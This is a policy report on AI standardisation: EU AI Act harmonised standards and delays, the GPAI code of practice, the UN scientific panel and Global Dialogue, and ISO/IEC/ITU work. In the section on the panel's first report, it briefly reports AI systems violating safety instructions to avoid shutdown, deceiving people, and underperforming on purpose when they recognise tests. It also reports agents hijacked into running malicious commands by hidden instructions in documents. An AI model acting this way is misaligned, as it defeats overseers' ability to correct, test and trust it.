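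Since 1985, EU legislators have written much of their product law as "essential requirements", for instance that a toy must not poison a child, and standards bodies have worked out the limits and the tests. The AI Act applies the same method to discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights, for which far fewer agreed tests exist.

### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The Act's most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Article 17 requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. The article lists 13 things the procedures must cover but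 leaves much open. For example, a company must state how often it will test its system, but the article sets no minimum.

A standard had to go through six steps before companies could rely on it to meet this requirement:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for it. In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. It replaced the request two years later to match the final text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
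2. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021, wrote a draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft.
3. The national bodies consulted the public and voted. Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, reported that the draft went out for comment in autumn 2025. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its catalogue entry for the standard. CEN and CENELEC published the text in July as EN 18286.
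4. The Commission assessed it. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether a standard agrees with the law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains tests that others can reproduce.
5. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
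6. The citation created a presumption of conformity. Authorities must now assume that a company following EN 18286 meets the requirements it covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. A company may still ignore the standard and show in some other way that it complies.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called EN 18286 "the first harmonized European standard" for the Act and said it "changes everything". Both claims were premature, since the standard had no legal effect until October. It also covers only a company's procedures, so a developer can follow it carefully and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates. The standards on data, accuracy and robustness should give a buyer more information about the product itself, but JTC 21 had not finished them.

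For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it conforms, and no outsider has to check the product before it goes on sale. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception, but even their providers can avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards in full. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The quality of the standards therefore matters a great deal, because in many cases only the provider will have checked the product against them before customers use it.

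### How international standards become European ones

Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, CEN can adopt an ISO standard or hold a vote in parallel with ISO, so that the same text becomes both international and European. CENELEC has a similar arrangement with IEC, now called the Frankfurt Agreement. Once a text becomes a European standard, the national members must publish it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The agreements spare experts from writing everything twice, and they give countries outside Europe some influence over European standards through their votes in ISO and IEC.

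But a standard adopted under these agreements does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission cites it. The Commission's request allows JTC 21 to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts only if their definitions and objectives are compatible with those of the Act, and with "Union values and principles".

The European Commission decided against using ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in 2023, for Article 17, although it was the obvious candidate. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" between the standard's and the Act's concepts of risk and between the purposes of their management systems.

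ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected a small number of disabled applicants, a company looking only at its own objectives might rank this as a minor risk because few customers would leave over it. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts regardless of the effect on the company. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask companies to consider effects on people, but it lets each organisation set its own objectives and decide which risks it will accept. The Commission had good reason to think this was too flexible for a legal requirement.

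The decision means more work for companies that had already paid for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. They can reuse many of their procedures, but the certificate gives them no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The decision might also lead to a complaint under the WTO rules on technical barriers to trade, and the EU would presumably answer that ISO/IEC 42001 was an inappropriate means of protecting people's rights.

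China has suggested that another international standard fared better. At a Chinese government press conference on 24 November, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance (reported in Fu, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). China led the work on this standard, which was published in 2024 and describes a process for managing the quality of data used in machine learning.

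European documents do not support the strongest reading of the statement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The harmonised standard on data quality was still in development. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists five major documents that JTC 21 has published, including a European report on data governance but not ISO/IEC 5259-4.

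Fan may have meant only that the Chinese-led standard is an informal reference, which JTC 21's experts could have drawn on for their own draft or an assessor could consult. He did not name the EU bodies, so it is hard to tell. Either way, following ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives a company no legal advantage under the AI Act.

### The missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

| Milestone | Original date | What happened |
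|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the ten sets of standards | April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC missed this date and a second one, in August 2025. They published the first standard in July 2026 |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | The EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | The EU moved the date to 2 August 2028 |

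CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. In its new request in June, the Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel" but gave the committees only until 31 August, ten weeks away. A later projection, in slides circulated in the Council of the European Union, put delivery in the second half of 2026.

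In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on an emergency measure, which they described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft did well enough in the public enquiry, they would publish it without the usual final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This would save months, but companies could then rely on a text with defects that reviewers had already pointed out. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a final vote anyway.

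In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission responded in November with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments under which the high-risk duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls December 2027 and August 2028 "backstop dates", the latest on which the duties could start.

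The European Parliament and the member states turned the backstops into fixed dates. This removed a flaw in the Commission's proposal, which would have given a company with experts in JTC 21 a reason to drag out the drafting, because a later standard could have meant later duties. The duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready, and a company without a standard to follow will have to show compliance by its own means.

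The new law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, only nine days before the original deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites both the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The law also made permanent changes, such as letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option the Act had reserved for the very smallest.

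The delay will have lasting effects because a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules begin may keep selling identical units without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The postponement gives companies up to 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. Frequent updates will eventually bring many of these systems under the rules, but a company that rarely changes its product could stay exempt for years.

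By late October 2026, only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request had a harmonised standard. JTC 21 has 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, but the published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which do not help a company claim a presumption of conformity. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

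The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet, but that it might publish guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, since it has far fewer technical specialists than industry does, but threatening to write the specifications might have made the committees work faster.

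The standards committees were slow, but much of the delay was predictable from the start. EN 18286 took 38 months from the first request to publication, about the same as an ordinary ISO standard. The Commission had allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, based on a law that was still changing.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. JTC 21 could not write standards in that time, so the Act provided for a code of practice.

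The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024. It appointed independent chairs, many of them academics, who wrote successive drafts. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government could comment. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by how much computing was used to train them.

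The code took ten months, less than a third of the time EN 18286 took. The chairs could settle a dispute by choosing a wording, whereas JTC 21 has to seek consensus and then win a vote of national bodies. The faster process had less legitimacy because the participants had no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, also complained that model developers had separate meetings with the chairs.

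Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their obligations, but it gives no presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign must convince the Commission by other means. The Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited" and removed the Commission's power to turn one into a generally valid EU rule. Under the Act, developers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. The Commission had not requested such a standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, and presents the code as a comparable tool.

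The code will probably be used to draft that standard, and companies' experience with it is already showing where the text needs more detail. Its eighth commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks, by allocating four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, is devoted to this commitment. It interprets the wording much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A standards committee would normally have worked out such details before publication. But developers have had the code to follow since 2025, while providers of high-risk systems had to wait until October 2026 for their first harmonised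 standard.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had signed the code, but signing it does not protect a company from such questions.

### Should standards bodies write this much of the law?

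Corporate Europe Observatory took its wider objections to the Ombudsman in 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the AI standards, that the public could not find out who was writing them, and that the Commission had a duty to fix these problems because the standards have legal force.

The evidence on whether companies dominate JTC 21 is poor. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the committee's experts work for. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, since large companies can put far more hours into the drafting than charities can.

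Other evidence favours the Commission. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives Small Business Standards, the Confederation, ANEC and an environmental group about €4.2 million a year in total for their work on standards of all kinds. That allows them to take part, though it is very little compared with what a large technology company can spend.

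The Commission also argued that writing the standards requires industry's expertise and that companies are their main users. This is true, but the argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. Industry engineers are well placed to specify how a system should log its activity, but they have no special authority to decide what counts as fair treatment.

A hypothetical tool flags possible benefit fraud in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 200 people have committed fraud, and in group B, 100 have. The tool catches 80 per cent of the fraud in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest people.

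| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest people flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are honest | 33% | 53% |

The error rates are identical, so by one common measure the tool treats both groups equally. Yet more than half the people it flags in group B are innocent, compared with a third in group A. When the groups have different rates of fraud, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both measures of fairness. Choosing which measure to require is a decision about rights, and if a standard requires neither, each company will make that decision itself.

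The Commission replied that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that it uses a checklist to instruct drafters not to interpret legal requirements. The European Parliament and member states can also object formally to a standard once it is in the Official Journal. These safeguards work better against obvious mistakes than against a choice like the one above, which may look like a technical detail. It is also hard to see how a standard could set a test for a vague legal requirement without interpreting it.

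Two EU court rulings have strengthened the critics' position. The first concerned crushed rock that James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had used under a youth centre in Dublin, where it swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the harmonised standard for such material was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, and that the Commission had to monitor in detail how such standards were made.

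The other ruling concerned public access to standards. Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling their texts, and most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*). Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). Anyone should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission now that it has legal effect, although national bodies can still sell it.

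The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft is not yet part of EU law, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading is defensible, but it means that people have a right to the text only when it is too late to change it. Before then, they can comment during the public enquiry if they know about it and approach their national standards body.

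Secrecy about the experts is harder to justify. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standards bodies and cited the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC. Yet that code tells participants not to reveal who said what in a meeting, or who the speakers work for, unless they have consent or the information is in the official minutes, which are not public. The Commission objects that applying the stricter rules for its own expert groups, which exclude people with conflicts of interest, would drive out AI developers. But it could ask experts to list their employers and clients without excluding anyone. IEEE already requires participants to disclose their employers, and technology companies still take part.

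The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the Commission's answers. In a follow-up letter, she asked what legal means the Commission had to make the process more open, given the standards' possible effect on fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and the Commission cannot rewrite the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC because they are private organisations. However, the Commission could make disclosure a condition of its next request for standards.

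## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The European Commission can request a standard, give it legal effect and help enforce the law behind it. The United Nations has no AI law to which it could attach a standard. In 2025 its member states created a scientific panel to assess AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss how to govern it. Neither has authority over governments, companies or standards bodies. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva five days later.

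### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed outside experts to advise on AI governance, a few months after he had welcomed the idea of an inspection agency for AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year and an exchange for AI standards. The advisers did not propose an inspection agency, though they thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the Panel resulted directly from the advisers' recommendation.

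Governments accepted the first two ideas almost at once. On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and called on standards bodies to work together on AI standards. They settled the details later, over several months of negotiations in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

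The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too, but did not.

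### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

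The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". It has no mandate to test anything and no right to see a company's unpublished results. By contrast, the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban could run worldwide trials of their methods.

The Dialogue meets once a year for no more than two days, though the advisers had proposed meeting twice a year. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the interoperability of different countries' approaches to governance. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. Because the summary is the co-chairs' own, governments don't have to negotiate it and it doesn't commit them to anything.

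The panel and the Dialogue may address only non-military AI. The UN has to support both from its existing resources, so they depend partly on voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. These contributions must be made public.

The resolution gives neither the panel nor the Dialogue a role in writing or commissioning standards, so a government that wants a new standard after the Dialogue still has to go through ISO, IEC or ITU.

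The phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. That process is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but it makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings later. The AI Panel can publish without anyone's approval, so it can write more freely, but governments can also disregard its findings more easily.

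### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended 40. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The 40 come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

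The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States asked for the vote, and that it and Paraguay opposed the list. The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member was too close to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

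The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements among themselves, and to publish these procedures. China wanted the Panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

American opposition could not stop the appointments, and it doesn't prevent the Panel from reading published research. It matters more for access to developers' unpublished records, because most of the leading developers are American and Washington is unlikely to press them to open those records to a UN body whose existence it rejects.

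### What the first report found

The panel's members had about three months to write its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), which shows some signs of haste. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives roughly 60 per cent compared with 1940, and only for the United States. The report also relies heavily on the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs.

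The Panel's discussion of the most serious risks concentrated on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own using software tools. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory experiments have violated safety instructions. The Panel concluded that nobody yet has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

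Its most concrete evidence is about hacking. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for security bugs, they fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers have also targeted agents themselves. They got widely used programming agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents would read.

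The Panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It cited studies showing that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but listed the size of this risk among the questions it could not yet answer.

The report's account of measurement is more useful to standards bodies than its list of risks, because it explains why a good test score may mean little:

1. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.
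2. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
3. The best models get nearly full marks on many tests, so the tests can no longer distinguish between them.
4. Models sometimes deceive people about what they know or can do.
5. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and might then hide a dangerous ability.
6. Agents work for long periods with different tools and permissions, and several agents together may behave in ways that no test of one agent would reveal.

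Keeping test questions secret helps prevent models from memorising the answers, and harder questions help when models already score near the maximum. Neither measure would catch a model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose. Researchers can look for this by training a second program to detect signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine that activity. The Panel also recommended monitoring systems after release, and argued that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, with its tools and users, instead of the model alone.

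Standards committees could help fill the gaps the Panel found. The Panel noted that laws and guidelines often call for human oversight without setting measurable requirements, such as when a person must intervene or which actions must be reversible. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company policies, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. Some have no measures at all, and others count only inputs.

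The Panel was less convincing on who should do this work. It listed the ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42 and IEEE alongside summits and industry groups, and described each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". SC 42 does have a narrow subject, but it is a standing committee, so "ad hoc" does not fit. The Panel then called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks among companies, governments and scientists. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but here it came close to doing so in favour of the UN, which created it.

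An annual report also has difficulty keeping up. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks grow between one report and the next by a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 to 2^(12/4) = 8

The Panel plans short briefs on subjects such as child safety and how well governance instruments work. These could help close the gap, but as of July the Panel had set no dates for them.

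### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue's meeting on 6 and 7 July drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue's co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN. Tammsaar hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. (Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.)

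Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four themes: the social, economic and technical effects of AI; the divide between countries with and without AI capacity; safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including interoperability; and human rights. Standards came up most directly under the third. Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, opened that session by arguing that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows broad agreement that such a method is needed, but much less agreement on who should provide it.

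| Speaker | What they asked for | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests before the 2027 Dialogue | Not specified |
| Australia | A common baseline built on existing work, including ISO's AI standards | ISO and other existing bodies |
| France | Common safety and security standards, and independent evaluation of models before release | UN organisations, for the standards |
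| Pakistan | Safety norms that all countries help to write as equals | UN processes and open standards bodies |
| Latvia | Shared tests, open benchmarks and minimum rules on the origin of training data | Not specified |
| Bangladesh | Binding legal duties combined with ethical standards | Not specified |
| IEC | International standards as the link between law and engineering practice | IEC, with ISO and others |

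Several speakers distinguished interoperability from uniformity. Brazil wanted different national systems to work together without limiting any state's right to regulate. An EU data protection official preferred the model of aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Uniform AI rules would need a treaty like aviation's Chicago Convention. No government in the session offered to negotiate one, though a Mexican academic asked for binding minimum rules.

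Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to comply with many countries' rules, said the company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different laws and standards. It found that similar terms came with different duties. For example, he said, ISO uses "transparency" to mean that a model can be explained, while the EU AI Act also requires logs and other evidence. The European Commission had a similar problem with ISO's definition of risk. Ahmed wanted the participants to map the rules at the level of individual controls, the specific things a company must do.

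A Japanese official was more optimistic, and said that Japan and its partners had compared the G7's voluntary code for AI developers with a framework from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and found far more similarities than gaps. Both accounts are plausible, because broad voluntary codes are easier to reconcile than detailed legal duties. But a company needs to know whether one set of tests will satisfy two regulators, and it can learn that only from a comparison of the detailed legal duties.

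Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, explained that weather services in 193 countries and territories trust one another's work because they exchange data in standard formats and can check every forecast against the weather that follows. AI safety lacks such a check. If a developer predicts that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, years without an attack would not show that the prediction was sound.

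Another panellist, who runs a software company, described how the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI systems to other software, became the industry's usual choice in about 18 months. Developers adopted it for convenience, as they had earlier communications standards, because they no longer had to build each connection separately. The protocol initially lacked adequate rules on what an agent is authorised to do, and its designers had to add them later.

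The session ended without giving a task to ISO, IEC, ITU or any other standards body. Its co-chairs called for a shared minimum baseline, independent testing and common ways to report incidents, and asked participants to submit their own priorities on Post-it notes. The Dialogue's overall summary is no more specific in its main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and wide effects, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The last includes support for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", but none of the four includes an assignment to write a standard.

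The Dialogue produced one practical result, an expanded online directory of the UN's own AI work, which makes it easier for governments to find help. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official reported that only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN organisation. This suggests that UN organisations need to coordinate their AI work more closely.

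### The argument for including everyone

Most countries have little say in how the world governs AI. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions. In Geneva, Pakistan's delegate warned that a few states and companies were writing safety standards that everyone else would have to accept. At the UN, the countries left out can at least object before the standards are finished.

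Inclusion can also make the standards better. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and a laboratory that tests only in English will miss this. The Panel gives an example from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". Safety tests also have to reflect how people use the technology. In East Africa, a test for fraud should cover scams that use mobile money.

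Although the invitation was open, not everyone was able to attend. An Indian researcher could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her statement on incident reporting. Several countries on the speakers' list, including Botswana and Togo, did not answer when the chairs called them. Despite the forum's wide membership, the session on safety and standards did not hear from those whose conduct the forum most needs to change, since no American or Chinese official spoke and neither did any of the companies that train the leading models.

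### No path from talk to action

Critics most often complain that the Dialogue does not lead to specific action. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting that governments needed to carry out their existing commitments, with funding and measurable progress. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a roadmap for turning the Dialogue's priorities into a sequence of actions. The resolution does not provide for such a plan before the second Dialogue, and the Geneva meeting had no power to adopt one.

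The format made it even harder to settle anything. Panellists had three minutes each, and most governments read statements about their national policies. The Universal Postal Union has to deal with automated customs decisions in 192 countries. Its representative spent most of the time on general principles, and the microphone cut out as they began to describe what the union had done about those decisions.

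Another criticism is that the process leaves out some subjects and actors. Neither the resolution nor the Dialogue places any duty on AI companies, even though the Panel found that private companies largely control decisions about safeguards and release. The day after the Dialogue, about 180 people met in Geneva to discuss human rights in AI, and the UN's human rights office helped launch a project on building human rights checks into product design, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The project may influence willing companies, but it was not a decision of the Dialogue.

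Excluding military AI probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since major powers would not have wanted a UN panel examining their weapons. But the boundary is artificial for general-purpose models. A model that finds flaws in widely used software can help a criminal gang or an army, and the Panel is allowed to assess only the criminal use. The Panel applied the same limit to chemical and biological weapons.

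Defenders reply that these criticisms judge the Dialogue against a purpose it never had. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described it in Geneva as a new way for countries to learn from one another and said it was not a top-down body. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a rare opportunity at a time when other channels for international cooperation are shrinking. Supporters can also point to the climate panel, which had no power to make rules either. Governments used its first assessment, issued in 1990, to negotiate a framework treaty within two years.

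The defenders are right that a stronger mandate was not available. The United States would hardly have let a resolution with binding powers pass without a vote, given what it said about the weaker version six months later. But the climate example supports their case less than it seems to, because many governments already wanted a treaty by 1990. Countries could also learn from one another without the Dialogue being so vague. The co-chairs could have published a list of the terms and test methods on which countries disagree, and invited specific standards bodies to respond, without making any rules. Costa Rica proposed something close to this, which would have been a better use of the second day than another round of national statements.

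### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Panel's first comprehensive report is also due that year, according to the United Nations (2026). This time the resolution requires the co-chairs to go beyond a summary and hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance".

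These understandings will not be binding, but governments will have to negotiate their wording, which nobody had to do in Geneva. Governments could keep them as general as the four areas of agreement or use them to identify a few technical tasks. A common format for reporting AI incidents is a good candidate. The United Arab Emirates and Latvia both complained that a country has no reliable way to warn others about a failure, and governments could adopt a format without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

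Someone would still have to take the request to a standards body. If national bodies proposed the format to SC 42 just after the New York meeting and the work took the usual three years, the standard would be ready in mid-2030. A Technical Specification or an ITU standard could be ready sooner.

The understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's next session, which begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue, and on what terms. The Panel's first 40 members are appointed until February 2029, so governments could change its mandate or let it lapse before their terms end.

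## ISO, IEC and ITU respond to the UN's call for AI standards

The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the UN's AI panel and dialogue, also called on standards bodies to work together on AI. ISO, IEC and ITU put a shared database of AI standards online within ten months and issued a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025. The three bodies already had hundreds of AI standards published or in draft, but few deal with the risks of frontier models. ITU's member states also disagree about how far beyond telecommunications its AI work should go.

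### What the database counts

ITU and its partners began building the AI Standards Exchange Database in October 2024 and launched it on 11 July 2025 at AI for Good, ITU's annual AI summit in Geneva. IEEE, the IETF and the AI Standards Hub also took part. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) reports that the database opened with more than 700 standards and technical reports, and that a committee of the contributing bodies would steer it. In a demonstration, an ITU official searched for standards on AI in health and found three from IEEE.

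Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, welcomed the database but told the standards bodies that their usual way of working was "not fit for purpose" for AI because it was too slow. He added that the number of standards, some of which might overlap, often confused governments and companies. The shared database helps with this confusion but does not speed up the drafting of standards.

By March 2026 the database had more than 800 entries, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). These include drafts and reports as well as finished standards. ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications of its own, which would make up nearly three-fifths of the database if all of them are included.

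Most of the work that ITU describes has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI, such as models that help people build weapons. One study group uses AI to manage networks, another predicts the quality of phone calls, and a third works on smart cities. The multimedia group, which has more than 150 AI-related standards, helped develop a method of compressing images. ITU's radio experts study how AI can monitor the use of frequencies.

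The database sorts its entries by industry and use, so counting those on AI safety or frontier models requires searching by keyword and reading the results. The ITU work closest to frontier risks is in Study Group 17, which is drafting standards on security threats to AI agents, how to decide whether to trust an agent, and how to manage agents' identities.

### The Seoul Statement

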